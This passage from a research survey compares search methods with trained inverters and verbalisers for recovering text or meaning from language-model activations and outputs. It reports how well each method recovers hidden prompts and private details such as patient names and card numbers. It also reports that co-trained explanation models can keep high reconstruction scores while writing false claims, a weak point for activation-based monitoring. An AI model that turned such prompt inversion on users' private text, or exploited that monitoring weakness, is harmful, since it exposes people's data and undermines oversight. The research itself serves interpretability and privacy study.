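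The results of Melamed and colleagues on twins, and those of Duan and colleagues, support testing the text on another model. If the target is a latent, the researcher first has to find a latent in the second model with similar dataset examples, because the one with the same number will have a different meaning. The second model should be pre-trained separately, since many adversarial texts in the collisions study still worked on a close relative of the original model. A string of only the recognisable words is a useful control because it shows whether the rest of the text contributes anything.

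Finally, one can compare the text's activations in other layers and latents with those of dataset examples, following Kervadec and colleagues and the 2025 study by Melamed and colleagues. A difference alone proves little, because classifiers can tell optimised strings from ordinary text even when both have the same effect. The latents that are usually active alongside the target are more informative. If a text strongly activates a latent for magnets but none of the latents for metal, physics or attraction that accompany it in ordinary passages, the match is more likely to be adversarial. A search that maximises only the target latent does not optimise the others, so their agreement is evidence against an adversarial match.

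## Search compared with trained decoders

A search begins again for every target, while a trained decoder does most of its work in advance, by learning from many pairs of texts and activations. Dong and colleagues built one to compare with their search algorithms, in four steps:

1. Run the target model on a large collection of texts and save the hidden states from one layer.
2. Add a small network that converts each hidden state to the vector size that T5 accepts. (T5 is a Google model that reads one text and writes another, such as a translation.)
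3. Train T5 and the small network to write the original text when they receive its hidden states.
4. Give them the hidden states of an unknown text and let T5 write.

This kind of decoder is an inverter, because it is meant to return the input itself. Other decoders describe an activation or answer questions about it. If the hidden state comes from a sentence about the 2002 awards of the Directors Guild of America, an inverter should output that sentence, while a describing decoder might output only that the text concerns an awards ceremony. The inverter's output is a candidate for the original text, so one can test it by running the model on it and comparing the hidden states, which isn't possible with a description.

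### Access and cost

Gradient-based search needs the model's weights, while training an inverter requires only submitting texts and observing the resulting activations. Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, need only text that the target model writes. They reverse the order of its tokens and train a new model to predict backwards from a response to its prompt.

An inverter also tolerates small differences between models. Dong and colleagues trained one on Llama-3.1 8B and gave it hidden states from Llama-3 8B. It reached a token F1 of 79 on long descriptions of mental health problems. Their search attack on Llama-3.1, which used a version of Llama-3 trained to imitate it, reached at most 31 on such texts. They suggest that the difference in weights moves the optimised vectors far enough to make a wrong token the nearest one. Random noise that slightly lowered the target model's accuracy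 had no effect on the inverter, but their search recovered nothing meaningful under the same kind of noise.

The disadvantage of a trained decoder is the compute needed to train it. Vec2Text, an inverter for sentence embeddings that Morris and colleagues introduced in 2023, is trained on 5 million pairs of passages and embeddings. According to Zhang and colleagues, this takes two days on four graphics cards, and each embedding model needs its own inverter. Their search takes 90 seconds per passage on a single comparable card, so it could process about 7,700 passages in the total card time needed to train Vec2Text. Search therefore uses less compute for a few hundred embeddings or for embeddings from many different models, while a trained inverter uses less for a million embeddings from one model.

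Decoders that describe activations can also require a lot of training data. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) reports training runs on 200,000 to 951,000 question-answer pairs, and the larger sets gave better results.

### Recovering text from the model's output

*GPT, But Backwards* compares an inverter with several search algorithms on the same task. The inverter was a T5 with 60 million parameters, trained on 400,000 texts of random tokens. The test used 10,000 other random texts of one to ten tokens, with outputs from TinyStories-33M. The first column below shows results when each method had the full logits for one output token, which contain no more information than one final hidden state. The second shows results when each method had 25 tokens of output text and no logits.

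| Method | Exact recovery from logits | Exact recovery from output text |
|---|---|---|
| SODA | 79.5% | 3.6% |
| Qu and colleagues' attack | 19.7% | 0.0% |
| PEZ | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| GCG | 11.8% | 1.7% |
| ARCA | 10.1% | 1.6% |
| Trained T5 | 3.9% | 0.5% |

With logits, T5 put only 4.0% of tokens in the right place, compared with 29% for GCG. T5's figure is barely higher than its rate of exact recovery, so it got almost no tokens right in the texts it failed to recover completely. The texts it did recover were probably mostly a single token long.

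Random text is particularly hard for a decoder because it relies on learned patterns of likely text. It hardly needs the activation to predict "time" after "Once upon a". In random text, any token can follow any other, so T5's earlier training on English doesn't help, and it has to infer each token from the logits alone. The training set is also small for that task, with about 2.2 million tokens, or 44 examples of each token in the vocabulary, spread over ten positions. SODA doesn't need to learn from examples because it computes the effect of any token from the model itself.

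The inverter did much better on natural text. From 25 tokens of output, it recovered 29.4% of excerpts from children's stories when trained on such stories, and 14.5% of Reddit comments when trained on Reddit comments. When it was trained on one kind of text and tested on the other, the rates fell to 9.9% for Reddit and 8.9% for the stories. SODA recovered 95.7% of the stories and 87.6% of the comments, but it had the logits. *GPT, But Backwards* doesn't report SODA's results on natural text without logits, so it is unclear which method is better when only output text is available.

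Another test measured how well each method recovered private details, such as names and card numbers, from 5,000 realistic texts of 15 to 24 tokens. No method recovered a whole text. SODA recovered 139 private tokens, less than 1% of the total, and T5 recovered four. This T5 had again been trained on random tokens, so the result is weak evidence of how an inverter trained on personal messages would perform.

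In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) also trained a T5 as an inverter, but with natural prompts and more training, using 2 million instructions. From the output probabilities for a single token of Llama 2 Chat's response, it exactly recovered 24% of new prompts from the same collection. These prompts average about 26 tokens in the sample that Dong and colleagues used. The longest text that SODA recovered had 17 tokens, and this took up to 100 parallel searches on a much smaller model. So for ordinary prompts and a single vector, a trained inverter may well be the better choice.

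That advantage depends on the prompts being familiar. With the same amount of output, Nazir and colleagues' inverter recovered only 3.2% of programming requests and 1.5% of prompts from a collection of conversations with an AI assistant. With probabilities for 64 successive tokens, exact recovery rose to 51% for the familiar collection, 60% for the programming requests and 13% for the conversations. They explain that more output helps because some parts of a prompt affect the output only later in the response.

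### Recovering text from hidden states

Dong and colleagues compared both approaches when the hidden state at every position is available. They report an F1 of 81.6 for their inverter on prompts of about 1,000 tokens and call this comparable to search with full access to the weights. Their detailed results vary much more by type of text. These F1 scores all come from a middle layer of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

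| Prompts | Inverter | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Short, similar to the training texts | 97 | 69 |
| Long, about mental health | 89 | about 97 |
| Long, about programming | 41 | 92 |

The comparison is only approximate. In the first row, the inverter worked on Llama-3.1 and the search on Llama-2. In the last row, the inverter was trained on Llama-3.1 but received hidden states from Llama-3. For the long prompts, Dong and colleagues tested the inverter on the 100 longest in each collection and the search on the 25 longest. But the difference on programming prompts is too large for these mismatches to explain. The long-prompt inverter was trained on about 9,500 general requests, and training it for longer didn't help with code. For one database query, it filled the answer with markers for unknown tokens.

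On Llama-3.3 70B, the two methods nearly tied on mental health prompts, where the inverter scored 91 and search scored 88. The inverter scored only 60 on programming prompts with the same model.

The search scores in the table are also well below the near-perfect recovery that Thomas and colleagues achieved by testing tokens one position at a time. When the weights and a hidden state for every token are available, no inverter described here is nearly as accurate as their method.

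### Different errors

Dong and colleagues found that search and inversion made different mistakes even when their scores were similar. Search replaced English words with tokens from other languages or stray symbols, which made the text harder to read but left part of its meaning intact. The inverter produced no such tokens but sometimes omitted whole sentences, especially from the middle or the end.

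A reader may not notice the second kind of error. In one test, Dong and colleagues used an earlier decoder that reconstructs a prompt from the model's response. The prompt was a 384-token message about a conflict with an ex-boyfriend over the care of two children. The decoder returned one short question about "the tension and tension that is causing you to go crazy". The question is in plain English and fits the message's mood, but it contains none of its facts.

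Bayes' rule helps to explain the difference. The probability that text x produced activation h is

P(x | h) ∝ P(h | x) P(x).

Search can test the first factor directly by running the model on x, whereas a decoder has to learn both factors from its training texts. If a decoder has learned that an activation is twice as likely after "Maryam" as after "Mary", but "Mary" is 20 times as common in its training texts, it will favour "Mary" by ten to one. When a decoder has learned little about an activation, the second factor dominates, and the decoder writes something typical of its training texts.

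Search without a fluency penalty has the opposite problem, because it ignores P(x).

### What the re-encoding check can show

Running the model on both "Mary" and "Maryam" would show that the inverter output the wrong name. More generally, a re-encoding check is good at catching fluent text that doesn't match the target. Inverters like Dong and colleagues' are trained only to reproduce words, not to match activations, so if their text produces almost exactly the target hidden state, that is strong evidence that the text is right.

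The check can't catch a search's typical error, because the search selected its text for passing that check. Whether this matters depends on how many texts match the target. When SODA was given the full logits, every text it accepted as a match in the tests was the original. A huge number of strings may match a latent's activation, and passing the check doesn't show whether a string is an example of the feature or an adversarial match.

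A decoder loses its advantage over search if the researcher generates many texts and keeps the one that matches best. Picking the best of a million texts is itself a search and can turn up an accidental match, which is unlikely with only eight. InversionView samples a decoder's outputs and keeps all those whose activations fall within a tolerance of the target, which avoids giving undue weight to one unusual text.

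A strict check would also have rejected Zhang and colleagues' corrections because they matched the target embedding less closely, even though they recovered more of the original words.

The check can be meaningless for a decoder that outputs descriptions. "French text" may correctly describe a latent that responds to French, but the phrase is in English, so it would not activate the latent. One could instead test the description by writing French and English sentences on the same topics and seeing whether only the French ones activate the latent.

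### Combining search and decoding

Vec2Text improves an inverter's guess by re-encoding it. It writes a first guess, computes the guess's embedding, and gives a trained corrector both that embedding and the target. The corrector rewrites the text, and the process repeats. The corrector therefore has information about how each guess is wrong, not just whether to accept or reject it. Because the method queries the embedding model in every round, it needs more computation per text than a simple inverter.

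Zhang and colleagues apply a trained corrector after the search. The corrector doesn't receive the target embedding, and they trained it in ten minutes on searches on only 400 documents. Those searches all used Contriever's embeddings, but the corrector improved the results for the other three embedding models more than for Contriever, so it must have learned something general about how search distorts text, such as the odd word order and repetition in the email about St. Lucie County.

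The combined method is less precise than Vec2Text, but it works immediately on a new embedding model and, according to Zhang and colleagues, handles noisy embeddings better.

A different combination might reduce the projection gap. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that optimises free embedding vectors and then asks the language model to express them in words, which avoids relying on the nearest tokens. A beam search generates several versions, and the method scores them with the objective it used for the vectors. The method targets the effect of a training dataset rather than an activation, but any objective will work if it can both train the vectors and score the text. Matching a hidden state or maximising a latent would qualify, though the study tried neither.

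### Descriptions that a second model can read

Researchers who want a description still need some way to check it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train a second model for this purpose. One model, the verbaliser, receives a hidden state h and writes a description z. The other, the reconstructor, reads only z and outputs a vector R(z). Training the two together minimises

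‖h − R(z)‖².

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always outputs the average hidden state and 1 if it reproduces every hidden state perfectly. Both models start as copies of the model under study. After preliminary training on summaries written by Claude, they score 0.3 to 0.4. Joint training raises the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The descriptions often contain false details that fit the topic. For a text about a historical dynasty, the verbaliser might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens.

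A good reconstruction score does not rule out such errors. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment in which the verbaliser began training by making implausible claims. By the end, the verbaliser and reconstructor together explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for an ordinary pair. Because the two models train together, the reconstructor can learn to interpret whatever the verbaliser writes. If the verbaliser always names the same wrong king for texts about a certain dynasty, that name is as useful to the reconstructor as the right one. A re-encoding check on an inverter's text is stricter because it uses the original model, which doesn't adapt to the inverter's mistakes.

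In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that reconstruction training makes descriptions more useful for predicting what the model will do but also adds more unsupported details, so a better score can come with more false claims. They changed the training so that a description must distinguish between whole distributions of possible activations, not just identify one point. This kept the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported details.

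A more direct solution is to judge each claim separately, as *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) does. Part of that study uses stories and market scenes built from fixed templates, so the correct content of each activation is known exactly.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether a description identifies something the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme after a line ending in "grab it", and the description of its hidden state mentioned "rabbit". They edited the description, replacing the rabbit, its habit and the carrots with a mouse, a house and cheese. They then used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors and added the difference to the model's hidden state. About half the time, the model produced a different word instead of "rabbit", usually "mouse" or "house". This is better evidence of whether the model uses the information than any reconstruction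 score, though it tests only the edited part of the description.

### Measuring invented details

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), an inverter uses the hidden state at the last token to write a candidate for the original text, and a separate model then answers questions using only that candidate. Researchers can then see whether a wrong answer comes from the recovered text or from the model that read it. The main test texts have at most 64 tokens.

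After ordinary training, the inverter generates eight candidate texts for each activation. A formula then scores each candidate against the original text. A candidate scores higher if it supports correct answers about the original's general topic and details, and if it contains the same names and numbers. Preference training then makes higher-scoring candidates more probable relative to lower-scoring ones.

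Four rounds of this training raised the average score on the questions from 0.46 to 0.61 with hidden states from Llama-3.1 8B. The best earlier decoder scored 0.49. However, the same language model supplied the rewards during training and judged the answers in this test, so the inverter may have learned that model's preferences. Repetition also increased. At least half of the four-word sequences were repeats in 28% of the final texts, up from fewer than 1% before preference training.

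Zhao and colleagues measured invention more directly with 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes. Each gives the patient's name, age, sex, main complaint and one other finding. The results below compare their inverter with three earlier decoders that answer questions directly from the activation. The last row shows the guesses of a model that had no information about the patient.

| Method | Correct name | Invented name | Age within two years | Correct sex |
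|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three earlier decoders | 1–9% | 87–99% | 32–39% | 99–100% |
| Inverter before preference training | 0% | 6% | 49% | 96% |
| Inverter after four rounds | 3% | 10% | 27% | 70% |
| No information | 0% | 0% | 20% | 70% |

The inverter invents far fewer names, but it seldom recovers the correct one. The reward for matching names and numbers can't explain the low rate of invention, which was even lower before preference training began. The two-stage design is a more likely reason, because a model reading a text without a name can say that none is given, while a decoder that has learned to answer every question will supply a name anyway. Preference training also made the inverter worse at recovering a patient's age and sex. After four rounds, it was no more accurate on sex than the model given no information.

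A decoder can invent few details simply by leaving details out, so a low rate of invented details does not by itself show that it is accurate. Zhao and colleagues also scored their inverter's texts against the originals, which are not available when an activation's source text is unknown. Because the inverter writes a candidate for the original text, they could instead have run the candidate back through the model and compared its activation with the target, but they did not measure this.

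Decoders that answer questions are also sensitive to how the question is worded. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that slightly rewording the prompt lowered performance by as much as 60% on a task about which country a food comes from. If the answer changes this much while the activation stays the same, the answer to a single wording is poor evidence of what the activation encodes.

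### Latents and directions

No published study appears to have run both a search and a trained decoder on the same SAE latents or directions. The comparisons above use hidden states or outputs, which have an original text to recover. The closest comparison for latents is the ContextBench experiment by Graham and colleagues, in which search almost always found text that produced higher activations than GPT-4o's text did. But GPT-4o had no access to the activations and had not been trained to decode them.

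A decoder needs a vector as input, but a latent's activation is a single number. A researcher could give the decoder the latent's direction instead. Decoders usually learn from complete hidden states, though, which combine many features, so a single direction may be unlike anything in their training data. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) comes closer to this case by applying a verbaliser to the difference between two activations, which is a direction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also mention decoders that learn to predict the labels of SAE latents. Such a decoder could repeat the errors in those labels, including the kind that search corrected for the latent that responds to the number "1".

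Comparing search with a decoder by activation alone would favour search, because only search optimises activation. A better test would give people or a language model either the text from a search or the decoder's description, and ask them to predict which new passages activate the latent. The test should also include random directions as a control, because a decoder can write a fluent description of any vector, even one that encodes nothing.
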